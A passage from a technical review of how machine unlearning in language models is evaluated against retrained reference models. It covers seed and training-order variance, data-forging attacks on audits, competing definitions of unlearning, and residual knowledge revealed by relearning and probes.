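On forgetting, DareU comes close to the retrained model on TOFU and gets a little over halfway to it on the abstracts. On retained data, it scores 0.11 to 0.20 below the retrained model, even though it trains on that data. One of these gaps, 0.120, is more than ten times the standard deviation between retrained models. The loss seems to be mostly in recall of the fine-tuning material. On a separate set of test questions, DareU with Llama2-7B scored 0.834 and the retrained model 0.818, a difference smaller than the spread between runs.

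The original model, included as a do-nothing control, is again closest to the retrained model on retained data, with gaps of 0.011 to 0.019. Lu and colleagues rank methods by a "Tug-of-War" score, which subtracts the gap to the retrained model from 1 for each set of questions and multiplies the results. For Llama2-7B on TOFU, the original model has a gap of 0.53 on the forget set, so it scores 0.455, compared with 0.816 for DareU. Unlike the harmonic mean in OpenUnlearning, this score is highest for a model that matches the retrained model on every set. The retrained model still recovers 17% to 38% of the correct text, and forgetting more than it does not raise the score.

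The retrained model's score can also show that a test is faulty. On TOFU, Lu and colleagues ran a membership inference attack, where a score of 0.5 means the attacker is guessing and 1 means it can always tell what the model was trained on. The retrained Llama2-7B scored 0.997, although it had never been trained on the forget set. They attribute this to differences in kind between the forgotten questions and the ones used for comparison. Without the retrained model, an evaluator could easily have taken a score like that from an unlearned model as proof that unlearning had failed.

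A fine-tuned reference has the same pretraining as the original model but a different last stage of training. This is the right comparison for a company that has fine-tuned a public model on customers' data and must remove one customer's data. It doesn't show what happens when the forget set was part of pretraining and later training built on what the model learned from it.

### References pretrained from scratch

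*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models from scratch to study memorisation. In each pair, the standard model learned from ordinary web text, and the perturbed model learned from the same text in nearly the same order, with passages from books, invented biographies, test questions and other texts inserted. The researchers randomly chose how many times to insert each text, from zero to 256. The main models have one or eight billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The insertions make up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one, and the researchers found no loss of general ability in the perturbed models.

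For the unlearning test, they took the largest perturbed model and the texts it had seen 256 times. Half of these texts were to be forgotten and half kept. The ideal result would match the standard model on the first half and the perturbed model on everything else. They tried three methods with a range of settings, once on book passages and once on biographies, and none reached this target. All three reduced the model's memorization of the texts to be forgotten, but they also damaged its performance on the half to be kept and on similar texts it had never seen. Replacing the general text used for retention with the texts to be kept did not change this pattern.

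These methods therefore removed more than the listed texts. The damage was to close neighbours of the forget set, so a utility check on distant subjects could easily have missed it. In the running example, removing the novelist's ten essays would also have made the model worse at essays by her contemporaries.

The standard model is not an exact reference for this task, because it was trained on none of the inserted texts, whereas a true retrained model would have been trained on the half to be kept. The target combines two models and assumes that learning one half has no effect on the other. Wei and colleagues checked for interference between types of text by training three smaller models, each with insertions of only one type, and found very little. It is less certain that texts of the same type don't interfere with each other. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, the models trained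 on some of the questions did worse than the standard models on the questions left out of their training.

Hubble also shows that memorisation depends on when and how often a text appears in training. When the insertions came only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them, but when they came only in the last quarter, it had memorised more than the ordinary perturbed model. TOFU's forget set comes at the very end of training, so the model probably retains it unusually well. For passages from little-known books, a loss-based attack perfectly distinguished texts seen 256 times from unseen ones, but for texts seen once it scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. The unlearning test used the texts seen 256 times. A novelist whose essays appeared once in a huge corpus would present a different problem, since there might be little to remove.

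### Many forget sets in one training run

Pretraining a separate reference for every possible request would take a lot of compute, but several experiments can share one training run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model, on 210 billion tokens with ten experiments running at once. These included inserting facts about invented entities, inserting answers to benchmark questions, and using the news articles from MUSE. The ten experiments changed 1.8% of the training data. The public version of the model, which was trained without them, is the reference for all ten.

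This works only if the experiments don't affect one another. To check in advance, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained a half-trained model on the data of one experiment at a time, at high concentration, and measured the outcomes of all the others after each. They found no significant effects between the experiments. The same procedure detected effects where one would expect them. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points.

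For unlearning, the method is better suited to measuring forgetting than retained performance. Each experiment has its own test of what the model learned, so the ten experiments give ten separate results, but they all share a single measure of general ability. On 10,000 held-out benchmark questions, the model with the experiments scored 55.15% and the reference 55.51%. This 0.36-point difference combines the effects of all ten experiments and is small enough to be sampling error. If one experiment had raised the score by two points and another had lowered it by two, the difference would look the same.

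### Filtering a whole subject out of pretraining

When a request covers a subject rather than a list of texts, the closest thing to a reference is a model pretrained on filtered data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons. They observed no loss in unrelated abilities compared with a model trained on the unfiltered data.

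A filtered model depends on the particular filter used. Any filter misses some relevant documents and removes some harmless ones, so the data it leaves differs from an exactly specified retain set. The harmless documents it removes matter most for retained performance. If a weapons filter also removed ordinary microbiology, the filtered model would be worse at microbiology, and an unlearned model that matched it there would have lost knowledge it was meant to keep. Finding no loss on unrelated subjects doesn't rule out such a loss.

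### How far retraining moves retained scores

These comparisons measure g, the gap between the original and retrained models on retained tasks. Such measurements are missing for large models.

| Data left out | Model | Retained score | Original | Reference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of TOFU | Llama-3.2-1B | TOFU utility | 0.599 | 0.591 | −0.008 |
| 10% of TOFU | Llama2-7B | ROUGE | 0.901 | 0.917 | +0.016 |
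| 10% of TOFU | Qwen3-8B | ROUGE | 0.808 | 0.827 | +0.019 |
| One of 20 subjects | Llama2-7B | ROUGE | 0.895 | 0.908 | +0.013 |
| One of 20 subjects | Qwen3-8B | ROUGE | 0.835 | 0.846 | +0.011 |
| 1.8% of pretraining tokens | OLMo-2-1B | Benchmark accuracy | 0.552 | 0.555 | +0.004 |

All the changes are below 0.02, and in five of the six rows the reference did slightly better. PURGE's score for general ability on RWKU fell by 0.036. If g were also at most 0.02 for a celebrity removed from Phi-3, that score would differ from the retrained model's by between 0.016 and 0.056. This range is much more useful than the regret bound, but it rests on an analogy between quite different models and scores.

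The analogy is reasonable for isolated facts. Invented authors have no connection to anything else the model knows, and most of the insertions in pretraining are similar. The analogy is much weaker for a forget set that taught the model a general skill, as the ten essays might have. None of the comparisons in the table removed material that the retained tasks depended on, so the small values of g partly reflect the choice of forget sets.

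The trends in the small models also don't show whether leaving out the same text would change a frontier model more or less than it changed them. In the Hubble results, larger models memorised texts after fewer repetitions, but training on a larger corpus weakened the memory of any given text. Frontier models have both more parameters and more training data than Hubble's. Even Llama 3, from 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble models.

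## Is there a single retrained model to compare with?

Retraining can produce different models depending on the random seed and the order of the training stages. A guarantee measured against "the retrained model" has to specify which one or hold for all of them.

### How much retrained models differ from one another

Lu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.009 on retained questions, so two retrained models could easily differ by 0.01. Retraining changed retained scores by about that much in most of the small comparisons.

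Suppose the developer retrains five times on the 990 documents, changing only the seed. The models' losses on a retained test are 2.02, 2.04, 2.05, 2.06 and 2.08 nats, with a mean of 2.05 and a standard deviation of 0.022. Her unlearned model has a loss of 2.07. With only one retrained model, she would have measured a gap anywhere from −0.01 to 0.05, depending on the seed. Her model's loss is 0.02 above the mean of all five, which is less than one standard deviation, so the gap is no evidence of damage. A loss of 2.15 would be 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, and a sixth retrained model would rarely do that badly. Establishing small gaps takes more runs. For example, she would need 20 retrained models to estimate the mean with a standard error of 0.005 nats.

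Zaradoukas and colleagues define the retrained model as the weights that minimise the loss on the retain set, which assumes that only one setting of the weights does so. This assumption matters less than one might expect for a regret bound, because a valid mirror-descent bound would hold for all five retrained models at once, each with its own constant. The retrained model with the lowest loss gives the strictest test, under which the average loss during training would have to approach 2.02 or fall below it.

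A claim that the unlearned model is close to the retrained one is harder to defend. Suppose half the seeds produce a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on some retained question, and the other half produce one that gives it 0.1. The KL divergence between the two kinds is 1.76 nats. An unlearned model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 matches the average, but the divergence from each retrained model to it is 0.37 nats, and any other probability would increase the divergence from one of the two kinds. No method could therefore guarantee a divergence below 0.3 nats for every seed.

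The organisers of the 2023 NeurIPS competition designed their test around this spread. The task, described in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), was to make a model that predicts age from photographs forget some of the people in its training data. For each forgotten photograph, the organisers record how confident every retrained and every unlearned model is in the correct answer. They then find the cut-off that best separates the retrained models from the unlearned ones and convert its error rates into an estimate of ε from the (ε, δ) definition. With δ = 0, if the best cut-off misclassifies 20% of each group, ε is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If it misclassifies half of each group, ε is zero.

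The most rigorous version of the test requires 1,024 new retrained models in each of 20 repetitions, or 20,480 in all. Reusing one set of 1,024 gave similar estimates and the same ranking of methods. The version that needs the least compute, which the competition used, also starts every unlearning run from the same original model. It underrated the most deterministic of the leading methods, perhaps because runs from one starting point can't cover the full range of retrained models. An LLM developer usually has only one original model, so she faces the same difficulty.

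A few retrained models can still show whether a difference is unusual. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten image classifiers without one class of images and compared every pair. Their main measure, CKA, is 1 when two networks arrange the same images in the same pattern internally. On retained images, pairs of retrained models scored between 0.914 and 0.936. Six of the seven unlearning methods scored clearly outside this interval, and the result for the seventh was inconclusive. An extra retrained model, used as a control, scored inside it. The original model scored 0.916, so a method that changed nothing would also score just inside the interval.

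A model can fall outside the interval without performing worse, because two networks can give the same answers with different internal activations. The method SCRUB scored only 0.819, but its accuracy on retained images was 98.98%, compared with 98.74% for the control.

Yong and colleagues also measured the direction in which retraining shifts the average activations away from the original model's. On images of the forgotten class, the shifts for different retrained models were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.96 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). On retained images, the similarities were 0.44 to 0.65. If the original and two retrained models were independent draws from the same distribution, the expected similarity would be about 0.5, because both shifts start from the same original. By this measure, leaving out the class changed the network's activations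 on retained images little more than a new seed would have.

### The order of training

Developers also choose the order of training deliberately, typically pretraining a language model, then instruction tuning it, and finally giving it safety training, with different data at each stage. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether one unlearning procedure can bring models with different training histories to the same retrained model.

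They measure the distance between an unlearned model θ_u and a retrained model θ_r on m test questions as the average squared difference between their predictions:

d(θ_u, θ_r) = (1/m) · Σ ‖Pred(θ_u, x_i) − Pred(θ_r, x_i)‖²

The unlearned model satisfies retrain equivalence if this distance is at most some tolerance ε. An unlearning method is local if it computes gradients only on the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO are local, and they take little compute because the amount doesn't grow with the size of the retain set.

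The theorem concerns linear regression with so many weights that different settings can fit the data equally well. One model trains on dataset A and then on B, and the other trains on B and then on A. Each stage includes a penalty for moving away from the weights of the previous stage, so the order leaves a trace. Both models then unlearn the same k examples by gradient ascent with step size η. If the rows of X are the inputs of these examples and y holds their target values, each step is

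θ_{t+1} = θ_t + (2η/k) · Xᵀ(Xθ_t − y).

Subtracting this equation for one model from the same equation for the other cancels y. The difference Δ between their weights therefore follows

Δ_{t+1} = (I + M)·Δ_t, with M = (2η/k)·XᵀX.

Every step multiplies the difference by the same matrix. The part of Δ that lies along the inputs of the forgotten examples grows each time, and the part perpendicular to them stays as it was. Yu and colleagues prove that, for data drawn from continuous distributions, the growing part is almost never zero at the start and that a test set with at least k questions will detect it. From some step onwards,

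d ≥ (σ²·‖PΔ_0‖²/4m) · (1 + ρ)^(2t),

where PΔ_0 is the part of the initial difference that grows, ρ is its average growth rate per step, and σ measures how strongly the test questions register it. Once the two models are more than 4ε apart, they can't both be within ε of the same retrained model. (The factor is 4 rather than 2 because d is a squared distance.)

Suppose the growth rate is 10% a step and the two models' predictions on a test question initially differ by 0.01. After 50 steps the difference has grown by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, to 1.17. If ε is 0.01, each prediction may be off by up to 0.1, so the two may differ by at most 0.2. The difference passes that limit at step 32.

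The theorem's conclusion is strong largely because gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. In the example, each model's own error on the forgotten data also grows by 10% a step, so a long enough run would carry both models away from any fixed target. The proof uses nothing about the retrained model except that it is fixed. Developers stop long before a run gets that far, so the practical question is whether the order matters within the first few steps.

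### Four training orders for language models

To find out, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five base Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: instruction following, TOFU's fictitious authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages stayed in the same order. The researchers then made each of the 20 resulting models unlearn the refusals using gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO in turn.

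This design gives all four orders the same target. Without the refusals, every history has the same three stages in the same order, so the retrained model is the same apart from its seed. A successful method should therefore make all four models roughly the same.

Their results differed. The table shows how much accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed after one pass of gradient ascent over the refusals.

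| Base model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | +0.387 | −0.079 | 0.000 | +0.001 | 0.466 |
| Llama3.1-8B | −0.052 | −0.091 | −0.143 | −0.022 | 0.121 |
| Llama2-13B | +0.121 | +0.193 | +0.187 | +0.362 | 0.241 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.018 | −0.006 | −0.181 | −0.554 | 0.572 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.059 | −0.075 | −0.225 | +0.007 | 0.284 |

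Yu and colleagues describe the results as accuracy drops that differ by over 20% between orders. The paper marks higher values as better, so the positive values appear to be gains. Either way, the orders differ by 24 and 28 percentage points for the two largest models, far more than the 0.02 by which retraining changed retained scores in the small comparisons.

Some of this gap reflects how much each model had forgotten. Unlearning was nearly always slowest when the refusals came last, which Yu and colleagues call a recency effect. With Qwen2.5-14B, the model that lost the most accuracy had also forgotten the most, so stopping all four models at the same level of forgetting might have narrowed the gap. Greater forgetting can't explain the result for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the model that saw the refusals last forgot the least but lost 55 points.

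The seed is another possible cause. Because of the cost, Yu and colleagues repeated runs with different seeds only for small models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, they report confidence intervals over four seeds for the probability of the refusals, but not for GSM8K. The intervals are narrow in the first few steps and then widen. The experiments leave little doubt that order affects forgetting in that model, but they don't separate the effect of order from that of the seed in the accuracy figures for the largest models.

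The order also affected the kind of forgetting. In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.2-3B learned two phrasings of each unsafe answer and a refusal, then unlearned one of the phrasings. In the two orders where the model had learned that phrasing first, both phrasings became less likely. In the other four possible orders, only the unlearned phrasing did.

Yu and colleagues conclude that no unlearning method can be local, ignore the training history, and achieve retrain equivalence all at once. Their result does not cover methods that use retained data or prepare for unlearning during training, nor does it cover certified procedures with stronger assumptions. Even for local methods, they prove it only for gradient ascent on a linear model, and their evidence for other cases is experimental.

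### Does the result apply to PURGE?

PURGE fits the definition of a local method fairly well. Its reward and KL penalty depend only on answers to the probes, which stand in for the missing forget set. Using a reference model in the penalty doesn't stop PURGE from being local, since Yu and colleagues count NPO as local and it also uses the original model.

A penalty of this kind can restrain the divergence between two histories, but it doesn't bring them together. In the linear example, add a penalty that pulls each model back towards its own starting point at every step by 15% of the distance. The difference then follows

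Δ_{t+1} = 1.1·Δ_t − 0.15·(Δ_t − Δ_0) = 0.95·Δ_t + 0.15·Δ_0,

which settles at three times its initial size instead of growing without limit. A prediction gap of 0.01 becomes 0.03.

That calculation assumes a fixed reference, as in the experiments of Balbastre and colleagues, where the reference remains the model from the start of reinforcement learning. PURGE's Algorithm 1 resets the reference every round, so each round starts from the difference left by the previous one. If each of five rounds tripled that difference, it would grow by a factor of 243.

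Unlike gradient ascent, PURGE stops pushing the model to forget once every answer in a group is clean, so the exponential growth in the theorem doesn't apply to it. Yu and colleagues did not test PURGE, and they leave open what role the recency effect plays in reinforcement learning, which also lowers the probability of unwanted answers.

The weaker conclusion, that the two histories can't both match one retrained model, doesn't depend on exponential growth. In the toy case where the policy is a table, PURGE never changes the row for the retained question. Suppose two original models, trained on the same documents in different orders, answer "yes" with probabilities of 0.654 and 0.600. These probabilities still differ by 0.054 after any number of updates, so they can't both be within 0.02 of the same retrained model's.

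A precise guarantee would have to compare the unlearned model with one retrained through the same stages in the same order, with only the forget set left out. The developer knows that order, but an outside auditor often doesn't.

### Forging a training record

Different data can also lead to the same weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) use this in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* to argue that nobody can prove unlearning from the weights alone.

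They start from the fact that each training update depends only on the average gradient over a small batch of examples. Suppose the model is a single number w, and the loss on a document with figure x is (w − x)². A batch with the figures 3 and 9 has an average gradient of 2(w − 6), and so does a batch with 5 and 7. If someone asks the developer to remove the document with the 9, she can leave the model unchanged and edit her training log to list 5 and 7 instead. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. An auditor who recomputes the update from the edited log will get the same weights.

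In real training the match is only approximate, but it improves with batch size because the averages of larger random batches lie closer to the overall average. Thudi and colleagues tested this on LeNet5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew random batches without the example to be removed and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the resulting weights were within about 10⁻⁶ of the recorded ones. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm that produced the model, and that an outsider must be able to audit how the developer ran that algorithm.

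This is a strong objection to any definition that requires only that some training run on the retain set could have produced these weights. Under such a definition, a developer could do nothing and call the result unlearning. The (ε, δ) definition instead depends on how likely ordinary retraining is to produce them, and a run with hand-picked batches is not ordinary retraining. Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer could also adjust how often each batch is drawn until the two distributions agree. But that changes the training procedure, which the definition holds fixed.

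A guarantee on retained performance is less vulnerable to forging than a claim that data was deleted, because the same weights perform the same regardless of which training log is true. Still, the possibility of forging means that finding a single run on the retain set that matches the unlearned model would prove little unless that run is typical.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) disputes how easily a forger could escape notice. It measured how much the weights vary when someone honestly recomputes an update. For a LeNet network on the same graphics chip, the variation was about 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of Thudi and colleagues' forging error. When forgers replaced every example in a batch, their errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest variation in two of the three number formats tested and about 100 times in the third.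 When they replaced only one example, the error was sometimes no larger than the honest variation.

The auditor also has to know how much variation to allow. Suliman and colleagues found that recomputing the LeNet updates on a different chip could raise the variation to 10⁻⁶. A limit of 10⁻⁸ would then reject a genuine log, but a limit of 10⁻⁶ might accept a forged one. They also describe a stricter proposal by Baluta and colleagues to allow no error, which works if the auditor has the original seeds, software and hardware.

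Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that examples able to imitate a given update to within ε are rare. Under mild conditions, the volume they occupy shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of an example and r is a smaller number that depends on the model's gradients. If d − r is 20, making ε ten times smaller cuts the bound on this volume by a factor of ten billion. The forged batch of 5 and 7 was easy to find because each document had only one dimension. Dixit and colleagues expect forged examples to look unnatural enough for statistical tests to detect, but proving that such examples are rare doesn't rule out a determined forger finding one. Evidence on language models is also limited, since the transformer that Suliman and colleagues tested had only about 658,000 parameters.

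Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation as a remedy, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes such a system. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that she carried out a computation correctly without revealing her data. But a developer can also compute correctly on a forged batch, so the system has to include separate protection against forging.

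## Is retraining the right standard for unlearning?

People can disagree about whether a developer should aim for the retrained model, even if she fixes the seed, the order of training and the log. The retrained model is the right standard for undoing the effect of listed documents. But retraining doesn't ensure that a model can no longer produce what those documents contained. And if the documents taught the model a general skill, matching the retrained model means giving up some of the original model's performance.

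### The case for a strict definition

In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No argue that researchers should speak of unlearning only when the aim is to match a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. Their general definition is

Dist(unlearned models, retrained models) ≤ τ,

where Dist is a distance between the two distributions and τ is a tolerance. Researchers may choose any reasonable distance, in weights or in behaviour, and the (ε, δ) definition is one such choice. They may not choose a different reference.

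The argument distinguishes facts about the training data from policy decisions. Whether an essay is in the forget set is a matter of record, but someone has to decide what a request to forget a subject covers. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it should also stop stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Forgetting Stephen King could mean forgetting his life, his novels, quotations from them or the films based on them. By the strict definition, PURGE's RWKU experiments, which include King as a target, measure suppression of knowledge, not unlearning.

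Critics object that nobody can retrain a frontier model for every request. Yoon, Jun and No answer that a goal doesn't change because it is hard to reach. A developer who can't retrain should name and justify a proxy reference, or make a weaker claim, such as that the model no longer discloses the content. This is convincing as an argument about terminology, but it doesn't make the stronger claim any easier to check, because nobody knows the proxy's error for large models.

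Another objection is that the retrained model may not be what anyone wants to deploy. If the ten essays are the only source on the novelist's childhood, the retrained model may invent an answer when asked about it, though a user would prefer "I don't know." It will also still give the library's opening date, which the novelist may take as proof that the removal failed. Yoon, Jun and No accept both points and regard both outcomes as correct. Removing evidence makes a model guess more, and a model is allowed to use whatever it learns from the retain set. If the developer wants the model to abstain, she has set a policy and should test the model against it.

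This reply defends the standard by limiting its purpose. Retraining defines what the model would have been without the data, but not whether that model is good. A guarantee of matching the retrained model therefore includes matching its mistakes. If the retrained model outputs a fabricated answer, an unlearned model that outputs "I don't know" is further from the standard, even if every user prefers that response.

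Yoon, Jun and No concede that when the only risk is that the model will reveal the information, a model that reliably declines to answer may be enough, but they caution that such refusals are fragile. Researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten content by rephrasing the question, training the model a little further, or storing its weights at lower precision.

### Two retrained models for one request

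Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish "untraining" listed examples from "unlearning" a whole concept, and give each goal its own retrained model. Let F be the listed examples and F_all every example in the training data that carries the concept. The reference for untraining is A(D∖F), and the reference for unlearning is A(D∖F_all). What *Position* calls unlearning is therefore what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, and both papers use the same reference for a list of documents. The papers differ when the target is a subject, for which Triantafillou and colleagues still define success by retraining if F_all is well defined.

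Memorisation and cross-influence determine how far apart the references are. An example's memorisation score is the probability that a model gets it right when trained on the full dataset, minus the probability when that example is left out. Suppose models trained on all 1,000 documents give the library's opening date correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without the essay that mentions it do so 93% of the time. The score is then 0.02. If only that essay names the novelist's childhood dog, the figures for the dog's name might be 80% and 1%, which gives a score of 0.79. Cross-influence is the same difference measured on another example, so it captures how training on one document affects what the model gets right elsewhere.

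If the forget set has low scores of both kinds, the correct way to untrain it is to leave the model unchanged, because the model already matches the retrained one. A test that always fails a do-nothing control would therefore be wrong here. Unlearning the concept, however, would still require a large change. The same contrast between untraining and unlearning arises for a single record in a model trained with differential privacy.

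Cross-influence is the quantity that matters for retained performance. Each reference leaves out a different set of documents, so each has its own gap g to the original model. These invented scores compare the two references for the novelist's ten essays and the 30 documents that discuss or quote her.

| Questions about | Original | Retrained without the 10 essays | Retrained without all 40 documents |
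|---|---|---|---|
| The novelist | 85 | 70 | 15 |
| Other novelists | 80 | 79 | 72 |
| School mathematics | 60 | 60 | 60 |

An unlearned model that scores 79 on other novelists matches the first reference and is seven points above the second. The choice of reference also changes which questions belong in the test of retained performance. The model should keep what the other 30 documents say about the novelist if the request covers only the essays, but must forget it if the request covers her as a subject.

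Methods that succeed at one task can fail at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data by Goel and colleagues. In those experiments, algorithms designed to work from a complete list of the corrupted examples failed catastrophically when given only part of it. Tests also transfer poorly between the two tasks. If a membership inference attack finds no trace of the ten essays, that is good evidence of untraining, but the model may still reproduce facts about the novelist from the other 30 documents.

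Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that the reference for a concept has its own weakness, because a developer often can't list F_all. Ten essays don't even determine what the concept is, since they are all examples of the novelist's work, of memoir and of writing about small towns.

### When the forget set taught a skill

A derived capability is a general skill that a model gained from training on the forget set. *Position* gives the example of a developer who trains a model on mathematical reasoning traces, which are step-by-step worked solutions. Another company's model wrote them, and she had no permission to use them. Her model becomes better at mathematics in general, and she later has to remove the traces. The scores below are invented, each out of 100.

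| Model | Problems in the traces | New mathematics problems | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 72 | 80 |
| Retrained | 50 | 55 | 80 |
| Unlearned, version A | 0 | 72 | 80 |
| Unlearned, version B | 52 | 56 | 79 |

Version A refuses every problem in the traces but keeps the skill it learned from them. A conventional evaluation, which counts failure on the forget set as forgetting and closeness to the original model as utility, would score it above version B on every measure, even though version B behaves like the retrained model. Yoon, Jun and No accept that if the retrained model lacks the skill, successful unlearning has to remove it. A method that preserves the skill may be useful, but they would call it suppression or editing.

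The two aims conflict because the original and retrained models differ by 17 points on new problems, so no model can be within eight points of both. The KL bound on utility in the PURGE paper leads to the same conclusion. On a scale from 0 to 1, matching the retrained model means changing the original's score by 0.17. The change can be at most √(KL/2), so the divergence from the original on these problems must be at least 2 × 0.17², or 0.058 nats per answer. A developer who kept the divergence there below 0.05 nats to protect utility could not match the retrained model.

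PURGE's regret theorem avoids this conflict only because the theorem is one-sided and version A is better than the retrained model. The theorem requires a change only where the forget set did harm. Suppose poisoned documents in the training data lower the original model's score to 60, and the retrained model scores 70. The unlearned model would then have to improve by about ten points. Both aims agree in this case, since everyone wants the damage undone. However, Yoon, Jun and No cite work by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing methods often failed to remove the effects of poisoned data.

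In practice, the developer may not know which version is right. If the retain set contains plenty of other worked solutions, the retrained model might score 71 on new problems, and keeping the skill, as version A does, would be correct. The developer can only find out from the retrained model's score or a good estimate of it. The small trained comparisons help little because none of them removed a skill of this kind. The lack of a retrained model is therefore most harmful in the cases where matching it would reduce performance the most.

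### Retrained models can still reproduce deleted text

People who ask for a text to be removed usually expect that the model will no longer be able to recite it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation by retraining in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The largest model did so for 175,813 documents.

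Next, they deleted every occurrence of these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. When they instead deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the share fell to about 1%.

Many of the sequences survived because they came from templates. A genealogy site, for instance, uses the same sentences for thousands of surnames, so deleting the page for one family leaves the wording on all the others. When Liu and colleagues searched the training data for text similar to a random sample of these sequences, they found near-duplicates of every one. The sequences that survived the strict filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had creatively reinvented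 a deleted text.

To defenders of the standard, this is correct behaviour, because the model learned the wording from documents it was allowed to use. If the original completes 100 listed passages and the retrained model completes 40, then an unlearned model that completes none has suppressed too much, even though it would get a perfect score on a test of suppression. The 40% figure is not an estimate for literary prose, because Liu and colleagues selected sequences that a model could already recite, which favours boilerplate. A retrained model would be able to complete passages from the novelist's essays mainly where reviewers had quoted them.

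A stricter definition of the forget set can remove much more of the reference model's training data. Exact filtering removed about 0.05% of the training tokens, but the five-token filter removed about 31%. A model trained on the remaining 69% lacks a lot of text that nobody asked to delete, and it could easily do worse on unrelated tasks for that reason alone. A single retrained model is therefore unlikely to both reproduce almost nothing from the listed documents and accurately show what they contributed to retained performance.

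An overlap filter can also miss altered copies of the forgotten text. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on copies of a passage in which they had replaced some of the tokens or changed the case of letters, so that no long run of tokens matched the original. Several models could then reproduce the passage. A reference model retrained on a retain set that passes the filter may therefore still be able to reproduce the forgotten text.

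### Matching outputs does not match the model

Even if the retrained model is the right target, the standard must still specify what about it the unlearned model has to match. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. Korean was the ability to forget, so the English-only model served as the retrained reference. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference's probabilities on text in both languages until the outputs were almost identical, with a KL divergence close to zero.

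The imitator had unlearned Korean by any comparison of outputs on such text. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, and the imitator regained the language much faster than the reference learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same reference, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did. The researchers found the same pattern at every learning rate they tried, and in an experiment where models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

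A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose its output on a forgotten question is the product a·b, and the right answer is 1. The retrained model has a = 0 and b = 0.1, and the imitator has a = 0 and b = 5. Both output 0, so no test of outputs can tell them apart. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with a step size of 0.01, raises a by 0.02·b. The retrained model's output becomes 0.0002 and the imitator's becomes 0.5, because the skill was still stored in the imitator's b and only a = 0 was suppressing it.

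This is evidence against output matching, but retraining itself still looks like a strong standard, since the retrained reference was among the slowest to relearn. It also favours defining unlearning by the distribution of weights rather than of outputs. Fine-tuning turns one set of weights into another, so if unlearning and retraining produce nearly the same distribution of weights, fine-tuning the results also produces nearly the same distribution. An (ε, δ) guarantee on weights therefore covers relearning, while a guarantee on outputs does not.

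Lee, Foote and colleagues propose running an ordinary unlearning method, then training a fresh or partly randomised model to imitate the result. At the strongest setting, the new model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the process used 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining would. The saving in labelling is larger, because the developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data as material to keep or forget.

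Studies of image classifiers look for the hidden remainder directly. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses only the activations of a network's last hidden layer. If the probe can still recognise the forgotten class, the network still separates those images from the rest internally. These are some of their results for removing one class of CIFAR-10 images:

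| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Accuracy of the probe on that class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Retrained | 0% | 77.4% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92.5% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that many methods mainly disconnect the final layer from features that remain intact, and show that changing the final layer alone can bring accuracy on the forgotten class close to zero. That fits the random-label method, whose probe accuracy is almost the same as the original network's, but it fits the other methods less well. The retrained network was never trained on the class, yet the probe recognises 77% of the class's images, because features learned for other classes also help to separate this one. Compared with the retrained network, SCRUB is about right and NegGrad+ has removed too much. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes,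 the probe scored 85.2% on the retrained network when one class was missing, higher than on the original network or on any of the standard unlearning methods. A high probe score is therefore evidence of failed unlearning only if it exceeds the retrained model's.

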